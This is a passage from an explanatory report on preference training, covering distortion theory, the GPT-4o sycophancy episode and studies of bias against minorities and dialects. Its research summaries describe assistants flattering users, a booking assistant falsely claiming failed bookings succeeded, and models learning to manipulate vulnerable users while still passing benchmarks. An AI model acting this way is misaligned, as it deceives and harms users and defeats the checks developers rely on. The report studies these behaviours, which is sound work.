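The larger β is, the smaller the group of poetry lovers that can cause this. In the construction Gölz and colleagues use for their proof, with β = 10, one user in 2,200 is enough, and average utility is about 220 times lower than it could be. However, β = 10 means that people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one only about once in 22,000 tries, and raters are surely less consistent than that. At more plausible values of β, the loss of average utility in the example is bad but not catastrophic.

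### When the comparisons match the model

The example works only if the comparison data is full of answers that the reference model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, answer this for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores. They find that the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model causes the exponential loss, and that disagreement among users isn't enough to produce it.

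They measure the mismatch with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. For penalty strengths in a range they call representative, distortion grows in proportion to β times B, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. B rises slowly because it is a logarithm. It is 6.9 for a thousandfold mismatch and 13.8 for a millionfold mismatch. Without a mismatch, distortion is at most a constant times β.

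| Method and assumptions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF without a KL penalty | Between about β and a multiple of β² |
| RLHF with a KL limit and mismatched data | Can grow exponentially in β |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and mismatch B | About β times B |
| RLHF with clipped rewards and matching data | At most a multiple of β |

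The two papers, both co-authored by Nika Haghtalab, are therefore compatible. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* goes further than the theorem when it describes the matched result as nearly as useful, on average, as the best possible model. The theorem shows that RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. At β = 4.6, that guarantee is only 43% of the best possible average, although typical cases may be much better than the worst case.

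Which result applies depends on how a developer collects comparisons. In the original method, the fine-tuned model writes the answers that raters compare, so the match should be close. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers, like those in PRISM, may have a larger mismatch. Asking for varied answers also creates a mismatch, but making a rare kind of answer ten times as common adds only about 2.3 to B.

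Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF can be unbounded, whatever the value of β. Negatively correlated sampling, the remedy for near-identical candidates, deliberately makes the draws dependent. The theorem doesn't show that this technique does harm, but the more favourable results assume independent draws.

Both papers also assume that raters are typical of users. If they aren't, distortion could be low for raters but much higher for users.

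### Why a good average can fail a minority

Suppose that only 5% of the students in the grant example have lower incomes, instead of 20%. The answer without the grant then has an average utility of 0.57, against about 0.53 for the answer that includes it. Training favours the answer with the higher average, and with a small λ the distortion is almost exactly 1. The lower-income students still get an answer worth nothing to them. This happens whenever they are fewer than one in eleven users, because the other users' small gains then add up to more than their loss. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a varied population.

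Distortion also compares the assistant only with policies that treat everyone alike. With the original 80–20 population, the best such policy always mentions the grant and averages 0.60. An assistant that knew which students needed the information and gave it only to them would average 0.68.

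## Training on ratings from live users

The guarantees about average utility assume that raters are typical of users. Letting users do the rating is one way to make this true. OpenAI has done this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several attractions of training on users' ratings. The ratings are free, so a developer can keep training without paying for new labels. Satisfied users use the product more, which helps the developer's business, and their ratings could help the assistant adapt to each person. Users also know things that hired raters have to guess, such as whether they wanted comfort or a list of things to do the day before a talk.

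But a user who approves of an answer may not have benefited from it. Suppose the panicking speaker asks whether their slides are good enough, and the assistant says they are excellent. The speaker gives the answer a thumbs up that evening. If the audience gets lost on the third slide the next day, the speaker is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on agreeable chatbots, cites a government survey of 1,019 South Koreans who had recently used generative AI. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. Any rating they gave at the end of the conversation came before they knew how the decision would turn out.

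A developer who adds up the clicks also loses track of who made them. Suppose 1,000 people try two versions of an assistant. The old version pleases 700 of them. The new one flatters more, which pleases another 100 people but puts off 40 who liked the old one. The total rises by 60, just as it would if the new version had pleased another 60 people and put off nobody.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

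OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the following year, each focused on personality and helpfulness. It rolled out the last of these on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

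The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and down. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It gave no measurement of how much the thumbs signal contributed.

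The formula for the optimal policy shows how one extra signal can have such an effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply about the speaker's slides 0.5 points above a flattering one, and the model initially gives each equally often. With λ = 0.1, training makes the candid reply 148 times as common as the flattering one. Now suppose the developer leaves the main signal unchanged but adds a thumbs signal that scores the flattering reply 0.8 points higher. The flattering reply's combined score is now 0.3 points higher, and training makes it 20 times as common as the candid one.

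OpenAI's checks before launch mostly came out well. Its standard evaluations looked good, though none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like the update. But the A/B tests used the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it helps users.

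The doubts came from expert testers, employees who talk to each new model before its release. Some told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

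By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among several default personalities. These promises address different problems. A choice of personalities helps people who want different things, but a user who prefers flattery could still choose the one that flatters most.

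### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint that followed. Some users complained about ChatGPT as a tool, saying that their workflows had broken or that they suspected their requests now went to cheaper models. Others felt that they had lost a companion. One user wrote in a Reddit post, which received 10,000 upvotes, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

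Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models they relied on had been a mistake. The company restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) said on 29 January that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. With those controls in place, OpenAI said it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

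People protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them built their own versions through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which still offered GPT-4o. OpenAI still retired the model, but business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

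The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people preferred GPT-4o. It is a share of all users, but most of them couldn't choose the model without paying. It also leaves out subscribers who used GPT-4o only on some days, and those who liked it better but stayed with the default. However, the new controls may have given some former enthusiasts what they wanted. The figure does show how little a small group affects a total, since the loss would have been hard to see in the usage statistics if all 100,000 people had stopped using ChatGPT.

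OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the retirement, while Platformer had recommended at least several months. OpenAI has since allowed more time for some changes. When it replaced the default model in May 2026, paid users could keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*.

### Taste, harm and attachment

The dispute is good evidence that people's tastes differ. Some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, while Platformer's columnist found its writing formulaic and never grew attached to it. Neither side was mistaken, and a warmth setting is a sensible response because each user's choice affects only their own answers. But the people who protested weren't a random sample of users, so the dispute doesn't show how many wanted each style.

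The fact that people liked GPT-4o doesn't show whether it harmed them. The April update encouraged some users to act on impulse, which could be bad for them even if they enjoyed the conversation. Platformer also cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. These conversations covered more than two years and several models, and people choose what to post, so the analysis doesn't show how often GPT-4o did this.

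A friendly tone may be fairly harmless by itself. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about conflicts. The chatbots either took the person's side or didn't, and sounded either warm or neutral. The Decoder reports that the warm tone did not significantly affect how much people blamed themselves or how willing they were to resolve the conflict. A developer could therefore offer a warm tone without automatic agreement.

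*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. A warmth setting may therefore change more than tone, so the developer should test whether the assistant still corrects mistakes when a user turns up the warmth.

Attachment is hard to classify as either taste or harm. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts. In the 30 days after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. The rise was larger, from 13% to 38%, among users of the companionship app Replika after it abruptly removed erotic roleplay in 2023. About 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed loss also mentioned mental health, using phrases such as "can't cope".

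These figures come from the wording of posts, not clinical assessments, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit probably use it more than most. Some of the complaints were also about lost tools. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or addiction.

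De Freitas doesn't think attachment to an AI is a problem in itself, since it can give people a sense of security. The risk is that the company can then hurt them by changing the product. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that GPT-4o's defenders blamed GPT-5.2's coldness partly on guardrails meant to detect health problems and discourage the relationships they had formed. If a developer treated their thumbs-down ratings as a matter of taste, training on those ratings would remove the guardrails.

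### Whether raters favour agreement

The idea that human feedback rewards sycophancy predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four writing tasks. They looked for a cause in existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both raters and reward models sometimes rated a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

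That study treated agreement with the user as a warning sign, but users are often right. So Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They applied this to three datasets of human choices and counted how often people preferred the more agreeable of the two answers.

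| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The overall preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The researchers conclude that raters don't simply teach models to flatter.

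The exceptions matter for training on live users because Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is the only one of the three datasets whose votes came from the website's own users instead of hired raters. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where crowdworkers talked to the model and chose between its replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. In Chatbot Arena, the gap also widened from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high.

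The comparison suggests that live users want more agreement than hired raters do, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing hired raters with users. It doesn't prove this, because the datasets differ in many other ways, including their topics and the models that wrote the answers.

Training can also amplify a weak preference, as it did the 60–40 vote for the warm answer. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the votes that weren't ties. At λ = 0.1, training on that split would make the more agreeable answer about 37 times as common as a less agreeable one that was otherwise identical and started out equally likely. Real answers differ in many other respects, and other reward signals can counteract this preference, as OpenAI's main signal did before April 2025.

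### What users like and what helps them

Several experiments have compared how much people like an agreeable chatbot with how it affects them. In one, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* and described by Lee, Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to choose a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

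People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The default chatbot's effects on enjoyment and effort were close to those of the affirming one.

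In Hall and Hart's study, ratings of enjoyment would have favoured the chatbot that made people think less. It's unclear whether the challenging chatbot did them more good, because the study measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. Each person also had only one conversation, on one kind of topic, so the study didn't test whether people would come to trust a challenging chatbot over several months or grow tired of it.

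Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by testing how often models endorse users' positions and conduct. According to Stanford's summary of the work (2026), the models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than people did in response to general advice questions and Reddit posts. When a message described harmful conduct, such as deceit or illegal acts, the models endorsed it 47% of the time.

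More than 2,400 people then chatted with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. According to the radio station WYSU (2026), those who used the sycophantic version became 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise, repair the situation or change their behaviour. They also preferred that version and trusted it more. Some of them may have been right, and people who say they are less willing to apologise may still do so. But the other person in the conflict may also be worse off as a result, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't include that person's opinion.

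Users may not notice when a chatbot is taking their side. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, mostly by presenting one-sided facts, but people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. An assistant could therefore tell the panicking speaker that their nerves are understandable and still point out that the third slide is confusing. Developers can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user liked the sympathy or the one-sided facts.

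### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues found that a few users who reward harmful answers can lead a model to produce them, despite everyone else's ratings, if the model can tell who those users are.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss compares pairs, so they used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate positive and negative examples. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

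In one of the four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges and approved if it encouraged them. In another, users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool always failed and the users couldn't see the error. The other two involved political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence and drug use. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or asked users if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same kind of behaviour.

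In those runs, every simulated user could be led to rate harmful answers highly, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. These users' background text implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' text implied that they were independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background text contained a cue other than gullibility.

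Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to sound advice, and the other two only to encouragement. Sound advice for everyone would get 98 thumbs-up, and encouragement for everyone would get two. Giving each group what it rewards would get all 100, so a developer watching the total would see approval rise from 98% to 100%. The training formula defines the best policy separately for each prompt, so a group's size doesn't matter if the prompt reveals which group the user belongs to.

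Small groups can therefore lose out in two ways. In the college-grant example, the model couldn't identify the lower-income students, so training made it give them the majority's answer. Here the model can identify the vulnerable users, and training makes it give them answers that they rate highly but that harm them.

Williams and colleagues point out that hired raters offer some protection against a model learning to target individuals, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Personal information makes targeting easier, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile before a request increased inappropriate agreement even without further training.

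Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

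The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's benchmark scores without fixing its behaviour, so a developer could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved. The researchers also read the reasoning the model produced before answering, in which it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

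Williams and colleagues simulated the users, partly because the experiment could have harmed real ones. They designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour and describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The models were also small by the standards of 2026. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often real users give ratings that would reward it, or whether any commercial assistant has learned to behave this way.

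### Asking for ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later, when the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that doesn't require the developer to wait.

They start from what a customer can know at the end of a conversation. The customer hasn't used the product yet, so their rating depends on what they expect to happen:

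value expected by the customer = Σ b(s) U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes s. U(s) is how much the customer would value an outcome, and b(s) is the probability they give it after talking to the assistant. The assistant can increase this sum by giving better advice or by making the customer too optimistic. Hindsight replaces the customer's estimate b(s) with a probability p(s) that doesn't depend on what the assistant told them.

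Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying an 8K television is worth 1 to the customer, buying any other is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one model is 8K and the customer is 90% sure it is, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, so immediate ratings favour the lie by 0.8. After the television arrives, the customer finds that the purchase was worth −1, so ratings given then favour the honest answer.

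In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model predicts what the customer will do and what will follow. The rater sees the predicted outcome before judging the conversation. The prediction can be wrong, but the assistant can't get a better rating by influencing it, because the predicting model doesn't have access to the assistant's claims.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played both the customers and the raters. When they trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' decisions fell. Training on hindsight ratings raised both in the shopping experiments.

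The researchers then tested two of the shopping assistants on 200 people recruited online, with half using each. They gave participants a requirement, let them question the assistant and asked for a rating. They then told buyers whether the item met the requirement, asked for a second rating and let them return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
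| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome, so an A/B test that counted only these ratings could not have shown which one misled its customers.

This is some of the best evidence for any of the remedies, because real people made decisions and saw what followed. But shopping suits the method unusually well, because the researchers gave each participant a clear requirement that was easy to check, such as 8K resolution in a television. Simulating what follows when someone confronts a partner is much harder, and the person may still not know years later whether they were right to do it. Liang and colleagues accept that such cases need more elaborate simulations. Training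 on shopping also had little effect on sycophancy elsewhere. The hindsight model scored 0.667 on a benchmark where lower is better, compared with 0.685 for the original model.

### Other remedies

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to reinforce a belief just to please the user. Lee describes a simulation by De la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech, in which eight models had 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. This instruction cut the number of answers that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. The researchers didn't test whether the instruction prevents harm to real people. Hall and Hart's results also suggest that users might like the corrected assistant less, which gives a company a reason not to make it the default.

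Another option is to correct the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking separately how raters respond to valid and invalid claims, then reweighting the records so that they don't reward agreement with claims that should be corrected. They measured the bias in the data, so their results don't show how much reweighting would change a trained assistant.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The same researchers trained a small Llama model with judges whose criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Developers who use an AI judge should therefore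 test what its criteria reward before training.

OpenAI's remedies were mostly procedural. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and try some models on volunteers first. These changes address the mistakes it made in April 2025, but the company's accounts don't measure their effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor, but Cheng and colleagues still used answers from GPT-5, among other models, to illustrate sycophancy.

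Giving long-term satisfaction more weight, as promised, would help when users later realise they are disappointed, for example with an unsuitable television, but it would help less when they stay pleased with something that is bad for them. Some of the people who asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o in February 2026 had been happy with it for many months. Their satisfaction would have raised the model's score on a long-term measure whether they were benefiting from the model or becoming dependent on it.

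## Measuring which users are served worse

An assistant can get worse for some users while the average result stays the same or improves. Researchers have to break the results down by group or by person to identify those users. They also have to run the same test on the model from before preference training to find out whether that training caused the decline.

### How to audit an assistant

To audit by group, an auditor computes a measure of quality, such as the share of correct answers, separately for each group. The auditor can use requests that members of each group wrote, but one group's requests may be harder. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the request the same and change only what reveals the group, for example by rewriting it in another dialect or adding a line about the user. Any consistent difference in the answers then comes from that change.

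An auditor finds gaps only between the groups they thought to compare. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite studies that found age and caste discrimination in language models, and they say most developers don't address it.

Auditing person by person avoids this problem. Each person judges a set of answers by their own standard, ideally without knowing which model wrote them. Using each person's own standard matters because people mean different things even by "truthful". However, each person has to judge many answers before the result is informative.

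Neither kind of audit reveals the cause of a gap. For that, the auditor compares the gap between groups A and B before and after training:

change in the gap = (A after − B after) − (A before − B before)

In the college-grant example, training with λ = 0.1 widened the gap between what the answers were worth to higher-income and lower-income students by 0.55, from 0.05 to 0.60. If pretraining had already led the model to leave out the grant 90% of the time, the answers would have been worth 0.59 to higher-income students and 0.10 to lower-income students before preference training. Preference training would then have added only 0.11 to the gap. Someone who tested only the finished assistant would find a gap of 0.60 in both cases.

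Supervised fine-tuning can also change the gap between users, so a full audit tests the base model, the fine-tuned model and the finished assistant. Outsiders often can't do this because companies may not release the intermediate versions. So researchers use open models, or compare a commercial model with an earlier one, though the two may differ in other ways.

### Whose opinions the models match

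Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with 60 groups in the US population. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They measured how closely these probabilities matched each group's answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An answer far from the group's, such as "not at all" when everyone said "a great deal", lowers a model's score more than a nearby answer does.

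All nine models predate GPT-4, so the results are dated. The table compares davinci, which OpenAI only pretrained, with text-davinci-003, which it also tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
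| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, matches every group less well than davinci does, and the drop is largest for conservatives and poorer people. Davinci matches liberals and conservatives almost equally, while text-davinci-003 matches liberals better by 0.038. Davinci matches the poorest group better than the richest by 0.024, while text-davinci-003 matches the richest better by 0.016.

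Averaging could produce this pattern without changing which answer the model favours, because strong optimisation against a pooled score would concentrate the model's probability on one answer. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another answer yes to a question. A model that says yes half the time scores 0.9 with both groups. If training raises its share of yes answers to 99%, its scores fall to 0.61 with the first group and 0.41 with the second, a gap of 0.20.

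The rater pool is another possible cause. The tuned OpenAI models' answers were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, and Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They do not claim that this explains the result, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial systems.

Some of the mismatch predates feedback training. Every model, including those with only pretraining, was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent worshippers. Feedback training also does not always reverse the pattern by income. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, still matched the poorest group better than the richest (0.813 versus 0.790).

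There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI's later training changed whose opinions its models matched, but only weak evidence that the raters caused the change. Even the first claim is uncertain, because davinci and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than feedback. A model can also serve people well without matching their opinions, since someone who wants help with a tax form may not care how the model answers opinion polls. When the researchers asked models to answer as a member of a given group, the match usually improved a little, but none of the disparities between groups disappeared.

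### Opinions across countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran a similar comparison across seven countries. They used small open models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are also now outdated. The base version of Llama 2 agreed with American opinion 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanian opinion and 1.4 points more than with Chinese opinion, but 2.5 points less than with Nigerian opinion. Llama 2 Chat, the finished assistant, agreed with American opinion more than with all three, by 4.5 points for Jordan, 3.1 for China and 3.5 for Nigeria. The difference between agreement with American opinion and agreement with opinion in countries such as Germany and Australia didn't change significantly.

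Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with supervised fine-tuning and then with human feedback, but it didn't release the version from between those two stages. The shift happened after pretraining, but we can't tell at which stage.

Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model behind another assistant, Starling. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely followed Americans' views in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. But the Starling assistant, which developers had trained against this reward model, still ranked countries much as its base model did. The researchers conclude that preference training has little influence on subjects that its prompts don't cover. A biased reward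 model can be a sign of a biased assistant, but auditors still have to test the assistant itself. The reward model's American slant didn't come directly from human raters, because Starling's developers used judgments from GPT-4.

### Dialects and languages

To compare dialects, Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Each model read a transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to name the word. Base Mistral succeeded about 8% of the time for every dialect. The table shows how many percentage points two different rounds of supervised fine-tuning added.

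| Speakers | Gain in Mistral SFT | Gain in OpenChat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 29.3 | 36.3 |
| Nigerian | 20.3 | 27.9 |
| Indian | 15.2 | 20.3 |

Across the models tested, the gap between dialects rose from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. In the two models shown here, nobody was worse off in absolute terms, but the models improved about twice as much for American speakers as for Indian speakers.

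Preference training contributed much less. It significantly raised accuracy for American English in the assistant Zephyr but made no significant difference in Starling. Both used GPT-4's judgments, as did three of the four finished assistants in the study, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when developers average human raters' judgments.

The timing of the gap strongly suggests that supervised fine-tuning caused it, but pretraining may already have given Mistral a better grasp of American English. That advantage would have been hard to see until fine-tuning taught the model to play the game, because a model that fails 92% of the time has little room to do worse for one group than another.

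Results for other languages varied with the fine-tuning data. About 13% of the examples used for an assistant called Tülu were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. Its reading comprehension improved in all nine languages tested. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English, and its accuracy at finding answers in a passage fell significantly in six of the nine. All four assistants got worse at finding answers in Bengali passages. Tülu's data contained 71 Bengali examples among roughly 1.3 million, and Zephyr's contained none. The choice of examples is therefore a convincing explanation, though Ryan and colleagues compared existing models and didn't vary the mix themselves.

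### Prejudice that feedback training hid

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether models judge people by how they write. They gave each model a tweet in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one version, the tweets in the two dialects had the same meaning. In a separate test, the researchers asked directly about African Americans. They scored the adjectives that each model associated most strongly with the group on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

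To see what feedback changed, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained on human feedback.

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The *Nature* text prints the first figure without its minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes it, and only the negative value fits the reported test statistic.

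GPT-3.5's top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt named the group, but "lazy" and "dirty" when it only contained the dialect. The difference between the two kinds of prompt grew from 0.93 to 2.08, almost entirely because answers improved when the prompt named the group. The change for dialect prompts was too small to distinguish from chance. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't establish that. It does support their narrower claim that feedback training hid the prejudice from anyone who tested for it by naming the group.

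The prejudice also affected simulated decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. These rates combine several models, most of which had no feedback training.

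Pretraining is the most likely source of the prejudice, because GPT-3 already had it. Hofmann and colleagues point to web text that mocks the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, so models see few ordinary examples of it. Feedback training probably just failed to correct the prejudice, since Hofmann and colleagues report that common feedback datasets include no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

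### Reward models and later tests

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias in the feedback stage. They used a rule-based method to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English and gave both versions to 17 reward models. Every model picked the better answer less often in the translated version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. For a request in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a number, but it reversed that ranking when the request was in African American English.

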